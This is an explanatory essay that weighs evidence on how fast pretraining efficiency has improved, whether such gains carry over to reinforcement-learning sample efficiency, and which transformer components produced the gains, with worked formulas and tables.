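# Algorithmic efficiency gains in pretraining and whether they carry over to reinforcement learning

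## The claim that pretraining gains also help reinforcement learning

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Pretraining now needs far less compute to reach a given result. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) sets out to explain an estimate that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. AI forecasters often assume that some of this gain helps RL too.

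Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, stated a testable version of this assumption. He wrote that many of the improvements behind the pretraining trend "should also transfer somewhat to RL sample efficiency", meaning how few attempts a model needs to reach a given level of performance. He was answering a question about the best evidence that RL methods were becoming more sample efficient. He named two sources of improvement. The first is better RL algorithms, in which he included the architectures and optimisers that also help pretraining. The second is smarter models, especially smarter base models, which are models that have been pretrained but have not yet undergone RL.

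He acknowledged that he had little evidence. Many papers claim large improvements in RL, but he found it hard to be confident in them, and AI companies publish no figures. He inferred that the companies had probably made substantial gains, mostly because they have strong reasons to try. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but he could not tell how much of the improvement came from RL algorithms. He supported the idea that smarter models learn from fewer samples with anecdotes and some results from the paper on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

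In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Greenblatt thinks research on pretraining loss "mostly will transfer" to RL, though he calls this very unclear because RL is such a different learning regime. The difference between "somewhat" and "mostly" matters for forecasts. If a developer splits its training compute evenly between pretraining and RL, and a year of research cuts the compute needed for pretraining to a third, the total depends on how much RL benefits. If RL compute also falls to a third, so does the total. If RL gains nothing, the total falls only to two thirds, an overall efficiency gain of 1.5 times. An even split is plausible, since Greenblatt guesses in the same post that the RL run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, used about as much compute as the pretraining of GPT-4.

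Any progress in RL could also have other explanations. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, doubts that training has become much more sample efficient over the last few years, and gives most of the credit to broader and better data. Greenblatt, in another post for Redwood Research (2025), attributed a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025 to better RL environments, the tasks and scoring programs on which models practise. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, he also suggested that RL on written-out reasoning could probably have produced fairly interesting results with GPT-3, a model from 2020, if someone had scaled it up and got the implementation details right. A company's RL results could therefore improve because of data or careful engineering, without any transfer from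 pretraining. Only experiments that hold data and engineering fixed can separate these explanations.

### What happens in each stage

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token at every position in a passage. The loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that came next. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of one gives a loss of zero. The training program averages the loss over a batch of text and computes its gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss.

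An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. The plainest one is stochastic gradient descent (SGD):

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $g$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the step size. Developers of large models mostly use AdamW instead. AdamW keeps a running average $m$ of past gradients, known as momentum, and a running average $v$ of their squares. It moves each parameter by $\eta\, m/(\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A parameter whose gradients are usually small therefore takes larger steps than it would under SGD with the same learning rate.

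The kind of RL that matters most here is RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model receives a prompt, for instance a competition maths problem, and writes one complete attempt, a rollout, which can run to thousands of tokens. A program checks the answer and returns a reward, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, write the gradient for the update that follows as

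$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

This is the policy gradient, where $J$ is the expected reward, $x$ is a prompt from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ is a rollout. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model, treated as a probability distribution over rollouts. $R$ is the reward, and $b$ is a baseline, roughly the expected reward on that prompt. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem and gets one right, and $b$ is the average reward of 0.25. The update then makes the right attempt more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and each wrong attempt less likely, with a weight of −0.25.

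Two algorithms built on this formula come up often. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far an update can move the model's probabilities from those that produced the rollouts, and takes its baseline from a value function, a learned estimate of future reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline instead of a value function.

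Pretraining and RL train the same network, usually with the same optimiser, so it is natural to expect gains in one to carry over to the other. Mukherjee and colleagues stress two differences that make this less obvious. First, a pretraining corpus stays fixed while the model learns from it, whereas in RL the latest version of the model produces the training data, so the data change with every update. Second, every token of text provides some outside information in pretraining, but an RL episode provides a small, fixed amount however long it runs. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates this at less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. An optimiser that works well in pretraining could keep or lose its advantage under those conditions, and the formulas alone aren't enough to tell which.

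### Putting a number on a pretraining gain

To ask whether better pretraining helps RL, one first needs a measure of "better". The usual one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with the formula

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{T^{b}}$$

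$N$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The term with $N$ is the penalty for finite model size, and the term with $T$ is the penalty for finite training. (The exponent $b$ is unrelated to the baseline $b$ in the policy gradient.) Training takes about $6NT$ floating-point operations (FLOP), so with a fixed amount of compute, a bigger model must be trained on fewer tokens, and the formula gives the best split. Researchers often call the formula the Chinchilla law, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test it.

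*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives fitted values for C4, a collection of web text: $E \approx 1.87$, $A \approx 521$, $B \approx 1488$, and $a = b \approx 0.353$. A model with one billion parameters takes about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP to train on 20 billion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.869 + 0.349 + 0.347 = 2.565, which corresponds to a typical probability of about one in 13 for the right token.

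Now let someone invent an optimiser that makes every token worth two, so that $2T$ replaces $T$ in the last term. On a fixed compute budget $C$, the product $NT$ equals $C/6$. Because the two exponents are equal, the product of the two penalty terms is fixed as well, and their sum is smallest when the terms are equal. The lowest loss within reach is therefore

$$L_{\min} = E + 2\sqrt{AB}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{-a/2}$$

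Doubling $T$ has the same effect on this expression as doubling $C$. The new optimiser therefore has a compute-equivalent gain of 2, meaning the old one would need twice the compute to match it. With the C4 values, the loss falls from 2.565 to 2.485, and the typical probability of the right token rises from one in 13 to one in 12.

That may look like a small gain from a doubling, and whether it affects RL is an empirical question. The formula also has weaknesses. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) presents tests in which the Chinchilla law extrapolated poorly from smaller runs to larger ones, and the error grew with the gap in compute. Gundlach and colleagues find that the gain from some algorithms depends on the amount of compute, in which case a single factor such as 2 holds only at the scale where it was measured. Loss is also an imperfect guide to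 performance on real tasks, as Greenblatt points out, so two base models with the same loss may not be equally good starting points for RL.

### Saving compute and saving rollouts

Compute efficiency in RL measures how little computation a run needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and sample efficiency measures how few rollouts it needs. A change can improve compute efficiency without affecting sample efficiency. Suppose a run takes 100,000 rollouts, and each uses 0.01 GPU-hours, including both generating the rollout and the update that uses it.

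| Change | Rollouts needed | GPU-hours per rollout | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100,000 | 0.010 | 1,000 |
| Each rollout costs half as much | 100,000 | 0.005 | 500 |
| Half as many rollouts suffice | 50,000 | 0.010 | 500 |
| Both | 50,000 | 0.005 | 250 |

Halving the compute per rollout saves as much compute as halving the number of rollouts, but needing fewer rollouts helps more when something other than compute is scarce. Greenblatt's understanding in 2025 was that a shortage of useful environments was holding back RL at the AI companies. Reducing the compute per rollout does little about such a shortage, while a model that learns as much from half the rollouts gets more out of each environment. Needing fewer rollouts also helps more when a task involves waiting for something outside the model, such as a software test that takes an hour to run.

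In an essay on the information in RL, Dwarkesh Patel similarly distinguishes the compute needed to obtain a sample from the number of bits the sample carries. He estimates that a single RL sample can take a million times as much compute as a pretraining sample, or more.

The compute used per rollout also has separate parts, and a change may affect only one of them. *RAPID* (Huang, Anupam and colleagues, 2025) attributes RL's heavy use of compute to the need for both inference (running the model to generate text) and backpropagation (computing gradients). Its method generates rollouts in large batches, then makes several smaller updates from each batch, correcting for changes in the model since the rollouts were generated. This cut running time by 11% to 34% on three benchmarks at similar or better accuracy, but it doesn't show that fewer rollouts were needed. The split also limits the gain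 from faster generation. If generation took up 70% of the GPU-hours in the example above, doubling its speed would reduce the total to 650 GPU-hours rather than 500.

Sample efficiency in pretraining concerns tokens rather than rollouts. *IMU-1* (2026) describes a 430-million-parameter model trained with changes to architecture and optimiser that together lowered training loss by 5.21% for the same number of tokens and training steps. Greenblatt's claim implies that changes like these would also reduce the number of rollouts needed in a later RL run.

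### How a gain could carry over

The most literal reading is direct transfer, where the same architecture or optimiser change also makes the RL updates more efficient. For optimisers, an experimenter can test this fairly cleanly by running the same RL recipe on one base model with two different optimisers, tuning the learning rate for each, and counting the rollouts each run needs to reach a given score. The result supports direct transfer if the optimiser that is more efficient in pretraining is also more efficient here by a similar factor, and counts against it if the two tie or the order reverses. Mukherjee and colleagues compared AdamW with SGD under RLVR and found that they reached roughly the same accuracy, although SGD does badly in pretraining, so direct transfer can't be a general rule for optimisers.

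Architectures are harder to test because a new one normally requires a new pretraining run, so the two base models differ in quality as well as in design. The experimenter would have to pretrain both to the same loss before starting RL, and even that might not make them equal, because loss tracks task performance only loosely.

Greenblatt's phrase "smarter base models" suggests that pretraining gains carry over to RL through the base model. Better pretraining produces a stronger starting model, which learns more from each rollout even with the same RL algorithm. GRPO shows how this might work. When every rollout in a group fails, every reward equals the group average, so $R - b$ is zero for each rollout and the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of at least one success in a group of eight rollouts, compared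 with 57% for a model that solves it 10% of the time. The stronger model therefore gets a usable signal from about seven times as many groups. This advantage eventually shrinks as the success rate rises, because a group in which every rollout succeeds also contributes nothing to the gradient.

Whether a pretraining gain helps RL also depends on how the developer uses it. In the C4 example, the better optimiser could reach a loss of 2.485 with the same compute as before, or the old loss of 2.565 with half the compute. A developer who chooses to save compute starts RL from a base model no better than before, so the gain doesn't carry over to RL through the base model.

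An experimenter could test this route by running the same RL on the same problems with base models that differ only in the quality of their pretraining. If the better models improve more per rollout, that is evidence for the route. But a stronger base model starts with a higher score, so it will tend to reach any target sooner even when both models improve at the same pace. A fairer comparison counts rollouts from the point at which the models have equal scores, or compares the slopes of their learning curves, though slopes are misleading near the top of a benchmark, where little room for improvement remains. Parallel curves would be evidence against transfer through the base model, and a weaker model steadily catching up would be stronger evidence against it.

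The remaining possibility is that a pretraining gain reduces the compute needed for each rollout, but not the number of rollouts needed. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, but gave Chinchilla 70 billion parameters and about four times as much data. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. Since the compute needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, its rollouts would also take about a quarter as much compute. RL on Chinchilla would therefore start from a better model and use less compute per attempt, though changing the ratio of data to parameters has no bearing on how an RL update works. The same is true of a better mix of pretraining data, another item on Greenblatt's list of things that lower next-token loss.

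Evidence for this kind of transfer would be less compute per rollout with the same number of rollouts. The transfer would fail if the more efficient model needed enough extra rollouts to cancel the saving, or if generation used too small a share of total compute for the saving to be noticeable. Even if it succeeded, it would support a different claim from Greenblatt's, which was about sample efficiency, because generating rollouts with less compute does not change sample efficiency. A forecaster who cares only about total compute can still count the saving.

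## How fast pretraining efficiency has improved

### The gain between two loss curves

The optimiser in the C4 example had a compute-equivalent gain of 2 at every budget. For many real changes, the gain varies with the budget, so Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function of compute. For an old training algorithm $A$ and a new one $A'$, the compute-equivalent gain is the function $f$ for which $A'$ with compute $C/f(C)$ performs as well as $A$ with compute $C$. "Algorithm" here covers the architecture, the optimiser and the rest of the training recipe.

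Their experiments supply two curves on which to try this. They trained small language models of two kinds on C4. One was the LSTM, a recurrent network that processes text one token at a time and was in wide use before 2017. The other was the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. They set the irreducible loss $E$ at 1.9 and fitted the best loss at each budget with

$$L_{\text{LSTM}} - 1.9 = 39.7\,C^{-0.067} \qquad L_{\text{transformer}} - 1.9 = 86.2\,C^{-0.093}$$

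To get the gain at a given loss, solve each equation for $C$ and divide. At a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needs about $8.5 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP and the transformer $1.25 \times 10^{15}$, so the gain is 6.8. At the lower loss of 4.4, the LSTM needs $8.4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP and the transformer $3.4 \times 10^{16}$, and the gain is about 25. (Gundlach and colleagues report 7.9 and 29, probably because the printed coefficients are rounded.) Setting the two losses equal gives the whole function:

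$$f(C) = \left(\frac{39.7}{86.2}\right)^{1/0.093} C^{\,1 - 0.067/0.093} \approx \frac{C^{0.28}}{4{,}200}$$

Every hundredfold increase in the LSTM's budget therefore multiplies the gain by about 3.6, even though neither algorithm changes. Budgets have grown steadily, so some of the progress that seems to come from new inventions could instead come from one old invention whose gain grows with scale. Anyone who quotes a yearly rate of progress has to either state the scale or assume that gains are the same at every scale.

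### The baseline from 2012 to 2023

In an early measurement of efficiency gains, published in 2020, Hernandez and Brown re-implemented popular open-source image classifiers. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. It fell by a factor of 1.7 a year, which means it halved about every 15 months.

The usual baseline for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected published results for more than 400 models from about 200 papers, rather than retraining old models, and evaluated 25 models themselves. The test texts were WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both drawn from Wikipedia, and the Penn Treebank, another standard collection. About 231 of the models had the publication date, parameter count, dataset size and loss that the analysis needed. They kept at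 most three models from each paper so that a few papers wouldn't dominate, which removed roughly 50 more.

They then took the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and let each parameter and each token become more effective over time:

$$L = \frac{A}{\left(N e^{g_N t}\right)^{a}} + \frac{B}{\left(T e^{g_T t}\right)^{b}}$$

Here $t$ is the number of years since a reference date, and $g_N$ and $g_T$ are yearly growth rates. They left out $E$ because they could not estimate it precisely from their data, and checked that this hardly changed the result. Since training compute is proportional to $NT$, effective compute grows at the rate $g_N + g_T$, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every $\ln 2/(g_N + g_T)$ years.

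Their central estimates are $g_N \approx 0.06$ and $g_T \approx 0.90$, which give a halving time of 0.72 years, a little under nine months. The two rates are hard to estimate separately from the data, and neither is statistically distinguishable from zero by itself. When one estimate is high the other is low, so their sum is better determined. The median halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A halving time of $h$ months means a yearly factor of $2^{12/h}$, so the compute needed to reach a fixed loss fell 2.7-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports this as roughly 2 to 6 times a year.

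The figure depends on the method. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that best predicted held-out models gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6. They also made a cruder check without a formula, looking for later models that matched a well-known earlier one with less compute. The halving time was 5.9 months for models that matched GPT-2, 6.9 for Gopher and 14.9 for Megatron-LM, so the choice of reference model changes the rate by a factor of 2.5. In the version they published at the NeurIPS conference, their preferred formula instead gives 6.1 months, and pooling across formulas gives 7.5, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5. The "threefold a year" that forecasters often quote fits the pooled figure.

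This estimate comes closer than most to measuring pretraining alone because it is based on loss on ordinary text. It still covers more than architectures and optimisers. Ho and colleagues point out that the method cannot separate better algorithms from better training text. They also estimate that longer context windows, which let a model use more preceding text, may have lowered loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as all algorithmic progress combined.

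The total of 22,000 extends this trend over a longer period, but sources disagree about how long. Gundlach and colleagues give the period as 2012–2023, which is eleven years, and elsewhere as "a ten year period". Ho and colleagues themselves count from 2014 to 2023, because 2014 is the date of the earliest model in their data whose training compute they know. The window is therefore nine years. A factor of 22,000 is 14.4 doublings, or one every 7.5 months over nine years, which is the pooled estimate in the conference version. The doubling time would be 8.3 months over ten years and 9.2 months over eleven.

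Small differences in the rate greatly change the total. At the preferred doubling time of 8.4 months, nine years of progress multiply efficiency by about 7,400, a third of the well-known figure of 22,000. Ho and colleagues call their own extrapolation naive and note that they did not observe a gain of 22,000, or even of 10,000, anywhere in their data, so the yearly factor is safer to use.

### Labs choose their budgets after seeing their algorithms

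The formula above makes algorithmic quality a function of the date alone, as if every developer had equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this could distort the rate. Looking only at the data term and taking logarithms, he writes the true relationship, in the notation used here, as

$$\ln L = \ln B - b\,(\ln T + g_T\,t + \varepsilon)$$

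where $\varepsilon$ is how far a developer's algorithms are ahead of the average for that date. Ho and colleagues had no measure of $\varepsilon$, so their fit leaves it out. That would do no harm if $\varepsilon$ were unrelated to the amount of data. But developers can test their algorithms in small experiments before they decide how much data to use.

Suppose two developers release models with the same loss in the same year, and the one with better algorithms used a tenth as much data as the other. A fit that leaves out $\varepsilon$ would attribute no effect to the extra data, so its value of $b$ would be too small. The estimate of $g_T$ is the coefficient on time divided by $b$, so it would be too large. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, which is just as easy to imagine, $b$ would be too large and $g_T$ too small. Whitfill does not claim to know which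 pattern is more common.

Whitfill notes that experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put $b$ at around 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gives 0.04. If selection explains the whole difference, Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. That factor applies to the growth rate, not to the total of 22,000. $g_T$ would fall from 0.90 to 0.10, and effective data would grow by 10% a year instead of 2.5-fold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate. Ho and colleagues instead attribute their low exponent to the range of compute in their data, where laws with small and large exponents predict similar slopes.

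Whitfill also ran simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data. The fit returned 93% when the correlation between $\varepsilon$ and the logarithm of dataset size was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5. The exact size of these errors depends, as he says, on how much he let developers differ, but even a moderate correlation can double the apparent rate or cut it by more than half.

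Developers do seem to differ a lot. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports gaps of up to 61 times between developers in the compute required for a given capability, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from advances that all developers shared over the period it covers. This supports Whitfill's premise without settling the direction of the bias. Anson Ho, the first-named author of the 2024 study, took the criticism seriously. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.)

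### Retraining the old recipes

As a remedy, Whitfill suggests experiments in which the researcher, not the developer, chooses the compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran such experiments in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 (GPT-2) to 2025 (OLMo-2), they picked a public model recipe and a public text corpus. They trained combinations of the two with budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOP, using the same tokenizer and context length throughout. Because loss can't be compared fairly across different corpora, they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

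Moving from the 2019 training recipe and corpus to those of 2025 cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 1.57 a year (1.49 to 1.65, one standard deviation either way). Most of the reduction came from the change in corpus. Over six years, the total reduction was about 15-fold, compared with more than 700-fold if the yearly factor had been three.

Patel and Han give several reasons why their rate is lower than Ho and colleagues'. Their largest run used less than a tenth of the compute of the one-billion-parameter model in the C4 example, and some changes may help only at larger scale or with longer contexts. They studied one recipe and one corpus per year, which may not have been the best available, and tuned little besides the learning rate. Quite different data might have done better on a benchmark of coding or problem solving. The experiment removes the bias that Whitfill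 described, but only by working at a far smaller scale than the models forecasters care about.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to bridge that gap by extrapolation. They combined their small-scale experiments with published estimates and projected the result to 2023 compute budgets, which gave a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times since 2012, or 2.1 times a year. The projection depends heavily on the two exponents in the loss curves above. When they changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the curves fixed at $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. The yearly gain varied less, from 1.8 to 2.6 times. A larger concern is that the curves come from models with fewer than 30 million parameters.

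### Estimates from benchmark scores

Loss on Wikipedia has little to do with why people use current models, and developers rarely publish it in comparable form. Several researchers have therefore studied how fast the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score falls. But benchmarks soon become so easy that they no longer distinguish new models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed this by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assigned each of 179 models a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best reproduced 1,324 published and in-house results.

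They then related a model's capability score $S$ to its training compute $F$:

$$S = k \ln F + q$$

The slope $k$ is how much capability increases with extra compute, and $q$ is the quality of the algorithms and data. Estimating $k$ requires models that differ in size but share a recipe, and Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families provided enough of these. The average slope was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, $q$ rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year.

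The exponential makes this estimate very sensitive to $k$. The estimate is 4 with the slope from Llama 2 and 20 with the slope from Llama 3.1, though each slope is based on only four models. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 slope but had no strong reason to discard it, and they give an overall range of 1 to 50. Following the models with the highest $q$ instead of the most capable ones raised their central estimate to 9. They also had to assume that $k$ is the same at every scale and in every year, but the LSTM and transformer curves show that it need not be.

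In December 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, published a still higher range of 16 to 60 times a year. Its upper end appears to be the top of the 3 to 60 range that *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, takes from the literature. Scher, who produced the MIRI estimate, measured catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match a level of capability falls once some model has reached it. He took score levels on an index compiled by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, found the models that reached each level with successively less compute, and fitted a line through them. The median across levels was about 16 times a year and the weighted mean about 58.

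Each line rests on a handful of models, and the slopes range from less than a fourfold gain a year to more than 19,000-fold. The choice of starting point also affects the slope. Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B reputedly used a lot of compute for what they can do, so they could easily be matched by later models with less. When Scher reran the analysis without those two, the mean fell to 44 but the median did not change, so they can't be the main explanation for the steep slopes. Missing data may also play a part, because developers of closed models seldom disclose their compute. If OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, the line for that level should start lower and fall less steeply.

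Other objections are that later models are more likely to have had their training tailored to the benchmarks, to have seen the test questions, and to have had RL for reasoning, which lets a model reach a score with less training but more computation per use. Scher accepted the first two as important limitations. He answered the third by arguing that reasoning training is algorithmic progress, just as the transformer was. His overall guess was a 20-fold efficiency gain per year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

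That answer is reasonable if the question is how soon other developers can match a dangerous capability, but it makes the number useless as a measure of the pretraining trend. The estimate of 6 times a year has the same problem, because every model that advanced the frontier in Ho, Denain and colleagues' data after October 2024 was a reasoning model. They dropped distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger one, but kept the reasoning models.

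The effect could be large. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Suppose a benchmark-based estimate shows a gain of 6 times a year for three years, or 216-fold, and that a factor of 10 came from the shift to reasoning. The remaining gain is about 22-fold, or 2.8 times a year, which is close to the 2024 estimate based on loss. A forecaster who used the full 6 as the pretraining rate and then added a benefit for RL would count the RL gains twice.

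| Estimate | What stays fixed | Models compared | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Patel and Han | Score on ten easy benchmarks | Small base models, retrained | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss on C4 | Small base models, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on WikiText and Penn Treebank | Published models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× (1.8–6.3) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | Released models, some with RL | 6× (1–50) |
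| Scher, for MIRI | Score on the Artificial Analysis index | Released models, some with RL | 16–60× |

Patel and Han also used benchmarks, but they scored base models they had trained themselves, so RL could not affect the result. In his review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho found that published estimates, with their error bars, ranged from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His best guess was 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He deliberately included post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes RL. He also thinks existing estimates miss some of the progress in post-training, because too few developers disclose how much compute they spend on it. A rate based on benchmarks can therefore include some RL progress without measuring it properly.

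*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares the loss-based rate with the yearly fall in the price of using openly available models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions. After adjusting for better hardware, that price fell 3.2-fold per year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8). The agreement between the two rates could be a coincidence rather than independent support for the loss-based rate, because price reflects the cost of running a finished model. A developer can lower that cost by training a smaller model for longer, which may save no training compute.

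The relevant pretraining rate for testing transfer to RL is therefore about 1.6 to 3 times a year, and could be lower if Whitfill's first-pass correction is roughly right. This range includes gains from better text, but Greenblatt's argument for direct transfer is about architectures and optimisers. In Patel and Han's experiment, updating the model recipe alone improved efficiency by only 1.24 times a year.

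## Which changes produced the pretraining gains

Gundlach and colleagues measured how much compute each component of a modern transformer saves and whether those savings change as the training budget grows. Most of the savings hardly change. The large exceptions, both from years ago, are the switch from the LSTM to the transformer and a correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and training tokens.

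### Removing one component at a time

An ablation removes one component of a system, or replaces it with its predecessor, and leaves the rest unchanged. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. For each variant, they tried several learning rates and recorded the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3 on C4, which every variant could reach.

| Component | Older choice | Newer choice | Gain |
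|---|---|---|---:|
| Place of normalisation | After each block's computation | Before it | 1.87× |
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum | AdamW | 1.67× |
| Positional encoding | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44× |
| Activation function | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Type of normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root | Cosine | under 1.05× |

Normalisation rescales the numbers in the network to keep them in a workable range. A positional encoding supplies the order of the tokens, and an activation function is the non-linear step inside each block. No single change produced a twofold gain. The optimiser gap is also smaller than one would expect from the poor reputation of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), because Gundlach and colleagues ran SGD with the small batches and high momentum that suit it.

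One experiment tested whether the gains multiply by using a "Retro" transformer, which combined the older activation function, positional encoding, normalisation and learning-rate schedule but kept AdamW. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern transformer would need 3.55 times less compute than the Retro one, but the measured factor was 1.33. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, where multiplication predicts 21.7. Most of this second shortfall comes from the first, because 21.7 is roughly the same predicted 3.55 multiplied by a sixfold gain from the LSTM to the Retro transformer.

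Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a recipe are suited to one another, much as a Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. If so, replacing one part hurts performance by more than that part contributed to progress. The size of the overlap is less certain than its existence, because the factor of 1.33 comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, while the single-component gains come from individual runs. In individual runs, the modern transformer's gain over the Retro one was a factor of 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55.

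*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Patel and Han, reports a similar overlap between data and model recipes. At a budget of $10^{19}$ FLOP, six years of data improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of recipe improvements reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If these savings multiplied, changing both would reduce compute by a factor of 44, but the measured reduction was only about 15-fold. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding their separate effects explains most of the variation in benchmark scores at one budget, but effects that add in benchmark scores do not necessarily multiply as compute savings. A forecaster who multiplies the published gains for individual techniques will probably overestimate the total.

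### Why the transformer's lead grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues next trained LSTMs, Retro transformers and modern transformers at a range of sizes, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. To give the LSTM a fair chance, they used one layer, because two layers did worse at every scale they tried. They also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, and this lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

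The fitted exponents were −0.067 for the LSTM, −0.089 for the Retro transformer and −0.093 for the modern one. The exponent determines how much more compute is needed to reduce the loss further. To cut the loss above the floor of 1.9 by a tenth, an LSTM needs $(1/0.9)^{1/0.067}$, or 4.8, times as much compute, and a modern transformer needs $(1/0.9)^{1/0.093}$, or 3.1, times as much. Each such cut therefore multiplies the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the modern transformer's by 4.8/3.1, about 1.55.

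The losses of 5.3 and 4.4 are about three such steps apart, so the gap grows from 7.9 at the first to 29 at the second. At the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared, the estimated gap was about 77. Ho and colleagues had estimated a factor of 60 for the same transition, and Sanderson and colleagues (2025) estimated 20 to 50 at budgets of around $10^{19}$ FLOP.

Two algorithms with the same exponent need the same proportional increase in compute for a given proportional reduction in loss, so the ratio between their compute requirements stays constant. The Retro and modern transformers have nearly the same exponent, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the changes between them as scale-invariant. Taken literally, the small difference in their exponents would still raise the modern version's advantage by a little over a fifth for every hundredfold increase in compute, or by a factor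 of just under two between $10^{16}$ FLOP and the budgets of 2023. That would save a developer substantial money, but it is small compared with the LSTM's growing disadvantage.

Newer experiments suggest that changes within the transformer can also alter the scaling exponent. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) found that the most effective change was model growth, which makes the network deeper partway through pretraining. Compared with a standard transformer, it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.55 at $10^{20}$ FLOP and 1.8 at $1.2 \times 10^{21}$, and the researchers project a factor of 2.7 at $10^{25}$. The result at $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ gives the method some support, because the loss of a 7.4-billion-parameter model trained with eight times the largest fitted budget fell on the predicted curve.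 The researchers think earlier studies missed the effect because those studies did not fit the best training settings separately for each architecture.

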